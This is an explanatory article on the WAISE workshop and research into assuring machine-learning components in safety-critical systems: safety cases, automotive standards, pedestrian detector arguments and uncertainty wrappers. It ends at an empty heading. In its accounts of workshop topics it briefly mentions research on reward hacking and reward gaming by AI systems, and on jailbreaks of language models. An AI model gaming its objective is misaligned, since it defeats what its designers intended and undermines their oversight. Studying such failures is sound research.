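# Assuring machine learning in critical systems: the research of the WAISE workshop at SAFECOMP

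## What WAISE is and the problem its papers address

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a one-day research meeting about machine learning in systems that can injure people, such as automated cars, drones, industrial robots and software that advises doctors. Researchers present work on how an engineer can show that such a system is safe enough to use. WAISE has taken place every year since 2018 on the workshop day of SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. A technical committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems set up SAFECOMP in 1979. The main programme in SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) still reflects those industrial roots, with papers on railway signalling, aircraft data networks and microcontrollers for cars.

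### Software without a specification

Safety engineers in those industries follow a fairly settled routine. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, describes its first steps. The engineer defines the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which the system is meant to work, and splits it into scenarios. For each scenario, the engineer looks for hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and determines what level of risk is socially acceptable. The engineer then derives requirements from this analysis and turns them into a specification precise enough to check a program against. For example, if the specification requires the brakes to respond to the pedal within a tenth of a second, a tester can time them and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the code that implements it.

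This routine fails at the specification for a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Developers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot write the rules. The standard example is perception, the task of turning sensor data such as camera images into a description of the system's surroundings. Nobody can state in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light, so developers collect labelled images and let an algorithm adjust millions of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels.

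Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki described the resulting problem in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* at WAISE 2019. Developers train the advanced functions of an automated vehicle from examples because these functions are hard or impossible to specify, but without a specification, nobody can properly verify the software. Salay and Czarnecki proposed specifying as much as possible. It may be impossible to define a pedestrian fully, but an engineer could still require, for instance, that a detected pedestrian is not six metres tall.

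Some familiar checks are also less useful for machine learning. A common measure of test quality in critical software is the share of a program's branches that the tests exercise. But a neural network runs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of images can exercise all of its code while the tester still knows almost nothing about what it will output for the next image.

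In its first call for papers, WAISE (2018) added two difficulties. One was "the inscrutability or opaqueness of the statistical models", which means an engineer can read every number in a trained network without learning why it gave a particular answer. The other was growing autonomy, which removes the person who might have caught a mistake. The organisers considered the combination especially troublesome in autonomous vehicles, assistive robots and factory robots that work alongside people.

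### Safety cases and standards

Much of the research at WAISE contributes to safety cases, also called assurance cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. For example, the claim that a delivery robot is safe on the pavements of one town might divide into claims about its brakes, top speed and obstacle detection. The obstacle detection claim would then rest on test results and an argument that the test sites resemble the town. British law has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil installations since the early 1990s. The form also suits learned components because it can combine several kinds of incomplete evidence, although a well-organised argument can still be wrong.

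Several standards specify what vehicle developers' evidence has to address. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. A fault may be random, such as a failed memory cell, or systematic, such as a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The rating, from A to D, determines how strict the development process has to be.

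A camera system can meet ISO 26262 in full and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. No part has failed, but the system doesn't perform well enough for the situation. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022 and known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers this kind of harm, along with misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. SOTIF sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers then try to shrink the hazardous categories. Situations that are both hazardous and unknown are hard to address because nobody can list them in advance. Learned perception falls largely under SOTIF because its typical errors come from limited performance rather than component failures.

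UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and sets out at length what it must cover, but leaves the choice of technology and methods to the developer. Philip Koopman, Uma Ferrell, Frank Fratrik and Michael Wagner presented this approach at WAISE 2019 in *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, while the standard was still a draft. They proposed that the standard should fix the scope of the safety case, that field experience should feed back into both the case and the standard, and that outside assessors should examine the result. Such a standard can keep up with changing technology, but assessing against it is hard work, because the assessor must judge whether an argument is good rather than tick off prescribed tests. Two years later at WAISE, Kenji Taguchi and Fuyuki Ishikawa presented a trial assessment of the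 safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit against UL 4600.

Unlike these three documents, ISO/PAS 8800 was written mainly for machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024, and it applies to road vehicles. It adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and SOTIF to learned components and gives guidance on training data, safety requirements, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later convert into one or withdraw.

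Outside the car industry, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) surveys how functional safety relates to AI, and a follow-on project, ISO/IEC 22440, is meant to turn the survey into requirements. IWASS (2026), a workshop on the safety of autonomous systems, lists both in the committee work of one speaker, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Regulation is changing too, and one position paper in SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) discusses the impact of a UN Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems.

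### Organisers, review and proceedings

Rob Alexander of the University of York announced the first WAISE workshop on 26 March 2018 in *Call for Papers* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists. He organised the workshop with Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath.

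Their steering committee brought together people who rarely appeared at the same events. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville were known for their work on whether people can keep control of very capable AI. Mark Nitzberg came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the safety of embedded software and self-driving cars. The other members were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French institute INRIA. This mix fitted the organisers' stated aim of joining "philosophy and theoretical science with applied science and engineering". Russell, Chatila and Koopman were still on the steering committee a year later, for WAISE (2019), but Alexander, Espinoza and Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible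 AI at Umeå University, had replaced Yampolskiy, Boujemaa and Nitzberg.

The first workshop opened with a keynote by Koopman on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicle safety. François Terrier later gave an invited talk on the difficulty of qualifying safety-critical components based on machine learning. Each of the six paper sessions ended in a debate, with at least one discussant appointed in advance to respond to the papers.

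At least three members of the programme committee review each submission. Full papers run to 12 pages and position papers to six. Springer publishes the accepted papers with those of the other SAFECOMP workshops in a joint volume of Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS). The workshops are deliberately less selective than the main conference. In 2018 the conference accepted 20 of 63 papers, while its workshops together accepted 49 of 73. The workshop chair, Erwin Schoitsch, explained that the workshops encouraged work in progress and potentially controversial topics. The workshops accepted 36 of 64 papers in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops. Proceedings* (2024) and 43 of 61 a year later. WAISE papers are peer reviewed, but they often report first results on small examples, which should be treated as preliminary.

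### How the subjects changed

The 2018 call listed 29 topics, many of which came from the debate about advanced AI more than from safety engineering. They included, in some form, all five research problems from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016): negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use). The organisers also invited papers on value alignment, goal alignment, the weaponization of AI and the trolley problem.

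Those last four were gone within a year. In WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024), the list had 26 entries, and engineering topics dominated. The organisers had added formal methods for trustworthy AI, and also the use of generative AI and large language models in engineering safety-critical systems. Of the older topics, reward hacking and distributional shift stayed on the list throughout. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too much or too difficult for people to check, was missing from the 2019 list and from WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) but returned in 2024.

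A call shows what organisers hoped to receive; the programmes show what researchers sent and reviewers accepted.

| Year and place | WAISE papers | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Västerås | 17 | Uncertainty in automated driving, reinforcement learning, moral responsibility, autonomous weapons |
| 2019, Turku | 13 | Partial specifications, uncertainty estimates, the approach behind UL 4600 |
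| 2020, online | 11 | Safety arguments for perception, uncertainty estimates, test coverage of neural networks |
| 2021, York | 10 | Label errors, clinical decision systems, conformance with UL 4600 |
| 2022, Munich | 7 | Object detection with statistical guarantees, verification of neural networks |
| 2025, Stockholm | 9 | Generative AI in safety analysis, image defects, jailbreaks of language models |

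Of the 17 papers that dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists under *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*, five dealt with ethics, human values or the psychology of AI. One set out design requirements for a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons. Another, co-written by Yampolskiy, proposed treating harmful AI behaviour like a mental disorder. Only one of the 13 papers listed under *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* dealt with these topics. It critiqued the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's views on whom a self-driving car should spare.

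More of the papers came to deal with perception and its errors. In 2019, Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach introduced uncertainty wrappers, which add to a model's output an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Safety arguments for components such as a pedestrian detector also became a regular subject. The programme in dblp's *40th SAFECOMP Workshops 2021* (2021) was still broad, with a paper on policy lessons from autonomous vehicles and another on reward gaming in small simulated worlds. All seven papers in dblp's *41st SAFECOMP Workshops 2022* (2022) were technical, and most were about neural networks, their robustness or their use in perception.

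Language models had entered the programme by 2025. The contents list of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (Törngren, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) includes a paper on making these models resist misuse, alongside more traditional work on how one-pixel image defects affect a neural network. Some work on ethics remained, with one paper examining how missing patient data affects a diabetes-related predictor and the fairness of using it.

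Other events now cover the subject too, so WAISE's smaller programmes do not mean that interest has fallen. In 2018, WAISE was the only one of the five SAFECOMP workshops with AI in its name. Alongside its ninth edition, in Valencia on 22 September 2026, SafeComp (2026) lists new workshops on dependable AI in embedded systems and on overreliance on AI in safety-critical fields. The main conference that week had its own session on the safety of AI-based systems. On the workshop day in September 2025, Koopman spoke on the subject at a neighbouring workshop called Safety Next, in a talk announced in Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025).

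### Language models as tools for safety analysis

Most WAISE papers are about assuring a learned model. A smaller group uses a model to help with the safety engineer's own work, above all with hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could cause harm. *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?*, by Simon Diemert and Jens Weber (WAISE 2023), proposes "co-hazard analysis", in which a human analyst describes a system to a language model and questions it about possible causes of a hazard. Diemert and Weber tried the method with ChatGPT on three increasingly complex versions of one simple system, graded the answers, and concluded that language models may be useful as support for human analysts. Their result concerns feasibility on an easy case, with a model that is now several generations old. Better models will give better answers, but the main difficulty will remain,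 which is that a model can omit hazards. An analyst can reject a wrong suggestion, but nothing in the list shows that a hazard is missing. Two papers at WAISE 2025 applied generative AI to other safety engineering tasks. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* concerns a technique in which the analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as a total loss of braking, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Uncovering Unsafe Feature Interactions in Vehicle Control Using Generative AI and Digital Twins* is about functions that behave well separately but conflict when they run together. It pairs the generative model with a software replica of the vehicle, so an engineer can simulate a suspected conflict and see whether it happens, which Diemert and Weber's chat sessions did not allow.

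## Arguing that a pedestrian detector is safe enough

A pedestrian detector takes in camera images and outputs a box around each person it finds. At WAISE 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and three colleagues from Bosch and the University of York used one to examine how much test results contribute to a safety case. Their paper, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, describes the detector's task as a contract with the rest of the vehicle. The contract lists assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that prams or street furniture may hide part of a person, and guarantees that must hold whenever the assumptions do. For example, the detector must miss less than a set percentage of pedestrians per frame and place each box within a set number of pixels of the true position. The paper does not specify the actual numbers.

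They identified six points at which a safety case built on this contract needs extra support. The developer has to argue that:

1. the assumptions about the operational design domain, and about the detector's connections to other components, are valid;
2. the performance required of the detector is enough to make the whole vehicle safe;
3. the training process, the type of model and its settings produce a detector that meets the requirements;
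4. the training data are good enough to produce such a detector;
5. the test data are good enough to support the claim about performance;
6. the results on those test data are good enough to support it.

Points 1 and 2 depend on the design of the whole vehicle. Burton and colleagues concentrated on points 5 and 6.

### From a perfect detector to a test score

They built up the claim about performance in four formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation. In the ideal case, the model M gives the correct output T for every input i that it could receive:

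M(i) = T(i) for all i

No detector achieves this, and nobody can write T down in full. The contract allows a weaker requirement. Whenever an input meets the assumptions A, the output meets the guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for all i

A box that is two pixels off can now pass, and images from outside the agreed conditions no longer count. But a single missed pedestrian could still refute the claim, so the next formula only requires the guarantees to hold with a probability above some level c:

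P(G | A) > c

Nobody can observe this probability directly, because it covers everything the detector will encounter in use. The developer only has a measurement E on a finite sample S, such as the share of tests passed. The last formula links the two. If the score on the sample exceeds a target t, the detector has the required probability of meeting its guarantees:

E(S) > t ⇒ P(G | A) > c

This is the weak step. The other formulas define what the developer wants to be true, but here the developer claims that a particular piece of evidence establishes it. A detector could pass 99.9% of tests on daytime images of adults in full view, and the developer would still know little about how it handles a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk.

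Burton and colleagues listed four claims that would strengthen the step. The sample must be able to reveal the faults that matter and must represent the conditions of use. The score must correlate with real performance. The result must extend to the whole domain, including failures whose causes nobody has identified yet.

### The experiment with hidden legs

The researchers then examined whether ordinary test data can reveal faults in detecting partly hidden people. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image recognition network, on CityPersons, a public collection of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. The network contains feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in an image a learned pattern occurs. The researchers looked for maps that responded to the lower half of the body. Using 383 test images from Munich, they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian and compared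 the maps with and without the mask. They counted a map as active if its average value was higher in the lower part of the box around the pedestrian than over the whole map.

The ten reported maps were active in 80 to 85% of cases without the mask, but only 5 to 25% with it. The network had therefore learned features that depend on seeing the lower body. A count of hits and misses would not have revealed this, because it doesn't show what caused each prediction. A developer who knows about the dependence can add suitable tests or retrain part of the network.

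The experiment is weaker evidence about danger on the road. The researchers had chosen these maps for their response to the lower body, and a blank patch gives almost any map less to respond to. They reported no comparison with masked upper bodies. They measured activity inside the network but not how many people the detector missed once their legs were hidden, and it may still have found them by their heads and shoulders.

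Even a direct count of misses supports only a limited claim. As an illustration (not from the paper), suppose a detector completes 383 independent, representative tests without a miss. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁸³. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.8%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.8%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so supporting a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a miss. Consecutive video frames don't count as independent tests, since a hundred frames of the same person are closer to one test than to a hundred.

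### Arguing from known weaknesses

Developers can also start from what tends to go wrong with neural networks and show that they have dealt with each problem. Two papers at WAISE 2020 took this approach. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, listed nine concerns and ten countermeasures from their work at Bosch.

| Concern | Examples of countermeasures |
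|---|---|
| The data do not match the real world | Planned data collection, testing |
| The world changes after training | Updates, reliable confidence estimates |
| Nobody can explain the network's decisions | Methods that highlight the decisive parts of an image |
| Behaviour in rare, critical situations is unknown | Targeted tests, random field tests |
| The network's stated confidence is unreliable | Better confidence estimates |
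| Small changes to the input alter the output | Training against deliberate attacks, testing |
| Test data overlap with training data | Rules for dividing the data |
| Labels are wrong | Labelling rules and checks |
| Performance measures ignore safety | Measures designed for the vehicle's task |

The last concern is that common performance measures ignore how dangerous a missed detection is. Willers and colleagues gave the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common measures count this miss the same as one directly in front of the bumper. They also ignore whether misses occur in consecutive frames. Tracking software can bridge a gap of one frame, but failing to detect a pedestrian for several frames in a row is much more serious.

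Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, organised a similar argument around four shortcomings of neural networks: their black-box nature, simple performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. They derived safety requirements from these, illustrated them with a pedestrian detector, and argued that a safety case needs diverse kinds of evidence. Schwalbe (2023) later argued that test data should also be diverse, covering the features people would name, the features the network has learned and problems known from experience. Test data chosen only by weather and road type could miss a dependence on visible legs like the one in the SqueezeNet experiment.

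### What the data have to be like

Several of the Bosch concerns are about data and translate fairly directly into requirements. The first requirement is that the data represent the operational design domain. Willers and colleagues proposed that developers list the relevant factors, such as weather, road types and objects, along with less obvious ones such as ageing sensors and small differences in camera mounting. Developers then check how often each variation occurs in the data. This check is necessary but incomplete, because a network responds to patterns of pixels and not to categories such as "rain", so developers also need to search the raw data for gaps that the list didn't anticipate.

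Test data must also be separate from training data. If a developer randomly splits the frames of a video between the two sets, almost identical frames end up in both, and the test partly measures what the network has memorized. Recording the test data on other days and in other places reduces this problem. Repeatedly adjusting a network until it passes the same test is a subtler form of the problem, because the team has in effect trained the network on the test data.

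Rare situations make these requirements harder to meet. A representative sample contains very few of them, so it barely tests the cases that may matter most. If the developer adds many more, the sample no longer represents normal use, so its overall score no longer estimates the failure rate on the road. Willers and colleagues raised the possibility of a separate dataset for rare situations, but noted that people can hardly predict which situations a network will handle poorly.

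People also draw most of the labels by hand, and can make mistakes. The network learns something false from a wrong label in the training data, and a wrong label in the test data can hide a failure. If the annotator and the detector both miss a pedestrian, the test records no error.

In 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems that brings such requirements into one process. Two of Burton's co-authors, Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins, also worked on it. AMLAS provides argument patterns for each stage, from setting safety requirements to deployment, and asks developers to justify their data under four headings. For a pedestrian detector, *relevance* means that the images resemble what the car's own cameras will record. *Completeness* means that they cover the full range of conditions, including combinations such as rain at night.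 *Accuracy* means that the labels and measurements are correct, and *balance* means that no group or situation is too scarce in the data. Developers must also document and justify any shortfall, but doing so doesn't show how much the shortfall adds to the failure rate.

### Incomplete lists and missing thresholds

An argument from known weaknesses is weak because nobody can show that the list is complete, so a developer who has dealt with every item may still have missed the one that causes an accident. The Bosch list later grew, and its successor, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), contains 14 concerns in four categories. Such lists are useful for deriving requirements that engineers can verify, and safety engineers were still using one in this way in 2025.

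The lists also set no thresholds. A developer can measure label errors, or the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, but neither measure has an established threshold for what is good enough. Willers and colleagues called it an open question when a concern is "sufficiently mitigated" and hoped that standards would eventually supply suitable processes and thresholds.

A group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany responded by dividing the safety case into two branches, both of which are necessary. The first argues that the developer has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the second that the probability of a dangerous error is below a fixed target. If the best available detector misses one stop sign in 200, its developer may have done everything practicable, but the car could still be unsafe.

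Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues worked out the fixed-target branch in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), using invented numbers for a stop sign detector on German roads. A dangerous error occurs when the detector wrongly reports that there is no stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, the detector must therefore miss fewer than 149. The limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of the images, because a detector that is slightly too weak could pass the test by chance.

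Kläs and colleagues then added other factors one at a time and calculated how low the failure rate in testing would have to be.

| Included in the calculation | Highest failure rate allowed in testing, with perfect labels | The same, with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the intended conditions in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus a monitor that flags some dangerous errors | 0.21% | 0.11% |
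| Plus a GPS check that the car is in Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It treats every output outside the intended conditions as a dangerous error. The monitor catches 85 of about 200 errors in a trial, but the calculation assumes it catches only 30%, the share that the trial supports at the chosen confidence level. Each wrong label counts as a hidden miss, so wrong labels in one image per thousand reduce the permitted number of observed misses from 148 to 63 when testing is used alone. In this example, correcting the labels would help more than adding the monitor.

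This answers the objection about thresholds well. It also helps with completeness, because a representative test counts failures regardless of cause. But the test still has to be representative, which is also the weak step in Burton's formulas. The estimate of how often a car leaves its intended conditions also usually depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues advised against taking numerical credit for general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs.

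### What a theorem prover found missing

The claims in a safety case also have to imply its conclusion, and a gap in the reasoning can be hard to see when the argument is written in ordinary language. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated a short argument about a pedestrian detector into formal logic. They checked it with PVS, a theorem prover, which accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises. The paper appeared in the proceedings of WAISE 2022.

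Cheng and colleagues began with intersection over union, the usual score for a predicted box. It is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes, divided by the area they cover together. A box that covers only four fifths of a pedestrian can score 0.8, while a box twice the necessary size that encloses the whole person scores 0.5. But if the car avoids only the area inside the box, the higher-scoring box is the one that could lead to a collision. They therefore called a detection safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one.

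To correct boxes that are too small, they propose that the developer measure how much the predicted boxes in each training image would have to grow to contain the labels. In their example, the largest factors were 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the software enlarges every box by these amounts when the car is in use.

The first version of the safety argument had two premises: the training data faithfully represent the operational design domain, and the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data. It concluded that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road. The conclusion does not follow, even with a very strong reading of the first premise. The proof also needs the uncontroversial rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. More importantly, it needs the claim that the labels enclose the actual pedestrians, so someone has to check the quality of the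 labels.

The omission also affects calculations of confidence in a safety case. Some researchers combine the confidence in individual pieces of evidence using formulas for merging degrees of belief, such as Dempster's rule. If confidence in both original premises is full, this method could yield full confidence in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore argued that the combined figure is at most an upper bound on confidence in the conclusion.

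The proof assumes that the detector behaves on the road as it does on the training data, which is the hardest part to show. Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

Later work has tried to handle premises that are only probable. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Burton and Zacchi, 2024) expresses safety contracts in subjective logic, which assigns each statement degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems, says that in a logically sound case every deductive step must be valid and every inductive step must reach a threshold of probability or credibility fixed in advance. By this standard, the repaired pedestrian argument has valid deductions, but its claim about the training data would still need evidence.

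### Deploying before the proof exists

A whole vehicle needs far more testing. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the same rule of 3 divided by the number of tests, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does better. Any substantial software update could call the result into question.

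In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (WAISE 2020), Koopman and Wagner argued that developers will therefore have to decide whether to deploy before they have statistical proof. They considered a developer with 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has roughly a one in three chance of being missing from the recordings, and therefore from the simulation. There may be many such events, and together they can be fairly common in a large fleet.

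Koopman and Wagner proposed that developers should deploy a car only when they have evidence to reasonably expect that it will be safe enough, and should then reduce the remaining uncertainty once the car is in use. This requires as much testing and analysis as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture. The feedback must include near misses, because they are usually much more common than crashes and reveal problems sooner. A developer who waits for several fatal crashes before acting has not met these conditions.

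The proposal is more realistic than demanding proof of safety at launch, but it exposes other road users to a risk that nobody has measured well. Koopman and Wagner gave no figure for how much uncertainty is tolerable at launch. They also relied heavily on safety culture, which is harder for an outside assessor to verify than a test result. They recognized that the proposal could be abused, and rejected the excuse that a developer can set low standards at first because later updates will fix the bugs.

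By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, ten times the road testing in Koopman and Wagner's example. But they drove those miles in a limited number of cities and with many versions of the software, so developers making a safety case for the current version still have to argue that the earlier miles are relevant to it.

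## Estimating when a model may be wrong

A failure rate from testing is an average over many conditions, but a car approaching a junction in heavy rain has to act on one image. The car's software needs an uncertainty estimate for each output so that, when an output is unusually likely to be wrong, it can slow down, take more images or check a map.

At WAISE 2018, Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer divided the sources of uncertainty into three types. *Model fit* covers the errors a model makes even on good images from the conditions it was built for. *Data quality*, which later papers call input quality, covers the extra errors caused by rain, darkness or a dirty lens. *Scope compliance* covers use outside the conditions the developer tested, such as driving in the United States with a model trained on German traffic signs.

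Each source of uncertainty needs a different kind of measurement. An ordinary test on clean images measures model fit. To measure the effect of data quality, the developer has to record the quality of each image and see how the error rate changes with it. For scope compliance, the running system can compare its location, speed or the date with the intended limits. Some gaps in scope are easy to overlook. For example, images collected only between May and October will probably include no signs covered in snow. A model can also leave its scope because the signs change, even if the car stays in the same area. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, noted that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

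### Why a network's own score is not enough

Most image classifiers already output a score for each possible label. The usual last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, if the raw outputs for three kinds of traffic sign are 5, 1 and 0, the first gets a score of about 98%.

This score only reflects how far one raw output exceeds the others, though it looks like a probability of being right. The scores also have to add up to 100%, so a network trained to recognise three signs will divide 100% among them even when the image shows an advertisement. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) write in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that the scores many types of model provide are mostly not real probabilities, and that they tend to be overconfident because they come from the same data as the model.

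A developer can correct some of this by rescaling the scores on separate data, so that outputs with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. But the network may lack the information needed for a good estimate. Kläs gave the example of image resolution, which doesn't help a network identify the object in an image. Training therefore tends to discard this information, even though low resolution is a good sign that the answer may be wrong. Rescaling also doesn't help with inputs unlike the data used for it. Networks tend to "fail silently" on such inputs and make overconfident errors, according to *SAFE Sensitivity Aware Features for Out of Distribution Object Detection* (2023).

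### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, propose estimating uncertainty outside the model. Their wrapper treats the model as a black box and can use information that the model never receives, such as a rain sensor reading. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how to build such a wrapper.

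The developer first lists quality factors, such as rain, darkness or distance, and chooses how to measure each. The developer then runs the model on labelled data and records the factors for each case and whether the model was right. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records, at each step choosing the split that best separates cases into groups with high and low error rates. It might first separate rainy cases from dry ones and then divide the rainy cases by distance. The finished tree sorts the cases into groups with different error rates.

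Error rates measured on the data used to build the tree would be too optimistic, because the algorithm chose the groups to fit that data. The developer therefore runs a second dataset through the finished tree. This calibration data must represent the intended use and contain none of the data used to build the tree. The developer then uses the number of errors in each group to calculate an upper bound on the group's true error rate, at a chosen confidence level.

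A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope, for instance from its GPS position. Kläs and Sembach counted every output outside the scope as wrong, the same worst-case assumption as in the stop sign calculation. If p is the upper bound for the current group and s is the probability of being out of scope, the combined estimate u is:

u = p(1 − s) + s

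The following example uses invented numbers (not from the papers), a confidence level of 95% and a 1% probability of being out of scope.

| Group | Errors in the calibration data | Upper bound on the error rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 10 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Rain | 10 in 100 | 16.4% | 17.2% |

In dry weather, more than a third of the combined estimate comes from the scope check. More calibration data would lower the bound for the group but not the amount the scope check adds.

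The example also shows that smaller groups have looser bounds. With one error in 100 cases, the observed error rate is 1%, the same as in the dry group, but the upper bound is 4.7% instead of 1.7%. A developer who divides the data by rain, darkness, distance and dirt all at once will get more specific groups with looser bounds. The confidence level applies to each group separately, so at 95%, up to one group in 20 can be expected to have a true error rate above its bound. This is one reason to use a stricter level in a safety case.

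*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates the wrapper with a network that has recognised a 50 km/h speed limit sign. At 99.99% confidence, the wrapper's upper limit on the uncertainty is below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany, 1.7% with 7 mm of rain per hour at the same place, and 100% if the GPS coordinates are in New York. The network's output is the same in all three cases.

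### How well wrappers work

Researchers usually judge uncertainty estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower scores are better. If a wrapper estimates a 2% chance of error, the squared difference is 0.0004 for a correct output and about 0.96 for an error. At WAISE 2020, Kläs and Jöckel used this score to examine each part of a wrapper for a pedestrian detector. They found that dividing the cases into groups made the estimates more specific, calibration made them more reliable, and the confidence limits made overconfidence less likely.

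Jöckel and colleagues tried wrappers on small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell in samples from 100 healthy donors. For one cell type, the Brier score fell from 0.00311 to 0.00286 when the wrapper also used the network's answer. More elaborate quality factors helped with some cell types but not with B and T cells, where the networks already made few errors. The wrappers also gave doctors lower and upper limits for the share of each cell type in a sample.

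The almost 2.3 million measurements in the calibration data came from only 33 of the donors. Measurements from one person's blood have a lot in common, so a bound that treats them as independent can be too tight. Similarly, consecutive video frames make a test look larger than it is.

Repeated measurements cause a similar problem while a car is driving. Suppose ten frames show the same traffic sign, and the model's output for each frame has an uncertainty of 10%. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten outputs are wrong would be one in ten billion. But dirt on the lens affects all ten frames, so the real chance could be close to 10%. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) discusses two other simple rules for combining the estimates. Taking the lowest of the ten tends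 to pick out overconfident estimates, while taking the highest loses much of the benefit of having ten frames.

Their own solution gives the decision tree information about the whole series, including its number of frames, how many agree with the combined answer and how many different answers occurred. They tested it on 1,307 image series from cars approaching German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of defect to the images, such as haze and motion blur, in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. Combining frames made the recognition more accurate, and the information about the series improved the uncertainty estimates.

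A decision tree also creates abrupt boundaries. If it splits cases at a distance of 15 metres, the estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average the results of many trees, were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret than a single tree and took more computation. An expert can read a single tree and object to a group of cases that makes no sense, which is an advantage in a safety case.

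### Conformal prediction

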